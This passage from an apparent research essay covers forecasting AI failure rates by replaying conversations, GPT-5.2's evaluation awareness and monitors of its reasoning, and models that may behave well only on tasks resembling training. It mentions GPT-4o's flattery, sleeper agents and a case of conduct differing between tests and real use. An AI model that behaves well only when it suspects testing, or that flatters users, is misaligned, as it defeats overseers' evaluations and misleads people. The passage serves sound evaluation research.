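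This method doesn't extrapolate to rarer inputs, unlike the forecasts that Jones and colleagues make from small tests. Williams and colleagues suggest adding a form of importance sampling, but concede that this won't help if a new model can do things that no user asked for in the old conversations. It also wouldn't help with Hilton's model, which doesn't fail until 2032.

Someone also has to recognise the failures in the sample. Replaying conversations would have shown OpenAI thousands of examples of GPT-4o's flattery, but without an instruction to count flattery, OpenAI would have had to rely on the search for new kinds of misbehaviour to discover it.

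An auditor with no access to a company's records can use a rougher version of this method to learn something about real failure rates, even from conversations that are years old. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better.

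### When the test is the condition

The school buses that Waymo's cars encountered were the same whether or not anyone was testing the cars, but a language model may be able to tell a test from real use. Its failures could then depend on whether it is being tested, a condition that is present in every test and absent afterwards. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that someone is testing it.

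Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also ran two monitors on the model's written reasoning. One flagged explicit statements that the model's alignment was being tested, and the other flagged *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone oversees or scores the model.

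| Measure | Standard evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as an evaluation when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about oversight | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row measures ability and the other two measure tendency. GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every evaluation when asked, but in most of them its reasoning didn't mention an alignment test. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

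Simulated deployment was much harder to recognise as an evaluation. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, and the rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

If half of all inputs were standard evaluations and half were real conversations, GPT-5.2's yes-or-no verdict alone would provide about 0.56 of a possible 0.69 nats of information about which was which. With that much information, Santos-Grueiro's bound allows any difference in behaviour between the two, including perfect conduct in tests and constant misconduct outside them. If the evaluations were simulated conversations instead, the verdict would provide about 0.00002 nats, which would limit the difference to less than 1%. The actual difference could be larger, because the conversations may contain clues that this verdict doesn't reflect, and newer models may be better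 at spotting them.

Recognising a test is harmless if it does not change how the model behaves. The evidence that models can recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that they behave differently as a result. When GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned testing or oversight, the monitors were more likely to judge that this had affected its decisions in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployment. But these judgements depend on how accurately and completely the model's reasoning reflects what drives its decisions, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to understand.

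A more convincing experiment would hold the task fixed and change only whether the model identifies it as a test. The IBM Research models whose safety depended on writing style come close to this, but their training deliberately rewarded that dependence.

A test could also overstate the danger, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may do things there that it wouldn't do to a real person.

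### Learning the set of tests

In 2026, alignment researchers described a worry about what happens when developers keep training on the failures they find. Companies choose the tasks they train models on, many of them because the results are easy to score. Suppose a model behaves well on tasks that resemble these and follows other tendencies on tasks that don't. The developers discover that it does careless work on, say, safety research, so they add that to the training tasks, and the model improves.

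The model may have become more conscientious in general, or the range of tasks it treats as training may have widened to include safety research, while its behaviour everywhere else stayed the same. Both would produce the same results on the new tasks. Developers could repeat the cycle many times and see success each time, while the failure remained in whatever tasks they hadn't yet included.

Under the checking reading, such a model checks whether each input looks like training data, and during training the result is always yes, or soon becomes yes. On training inputs, only inspecting the model's internals could reveal this check.

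Some earlier results partly fit this picture. Some sleeper agents only learned to recognise their trigger more exactly, and safety training on chats left other models misaligned in agentic tasks. But Go programs also kept losing to new kinds of ring, and they presumably have no notion of a training task. Repairs can therefore stay narrow even when a model doesn't check whether it is doing a training task, so narrow repairs alone aren't evidence of such a check.

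In other cases, however, training changed behaviour beyond the conditions it covered. CoinRun agents learned to find coins well outside the region where training had placed them, and Xu and colleagues' training on 2025 prompts also changed behaviour on 2026 prompts. Neither result would be expected if training only ever taught models where its own boundaries lay.

In their deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's behaviour on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment with its behaviour on conversations from its own. If GPT-5.4 had learned to behave well only in the older situations, it should have misbehaved much more in the new ones. Once the researchers set aside faults in the simulated software, the rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This is evidence against a large effect on everyday misbehaviour, but the effect could still be large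 for failures too rare for the simulation to measure. The test would be stronger if outsiders knew whether GPT-5.4 was trained on any of the older conversations.

Developers could address this worry by frequently training models on recent conversations from real use, so that little remains outside the training data. This might close the gap between kinds of task, but it can't fully close the gap in time, because a live conversation always happens later than everything in training. A request that mentions last week's news or a new version of a program reveals roughly when it was written. The close match between simulated and real conversations doesn't settle whether a model could use such clues, because Williams and colleagues compared them by replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations, so both sets came from the same months.
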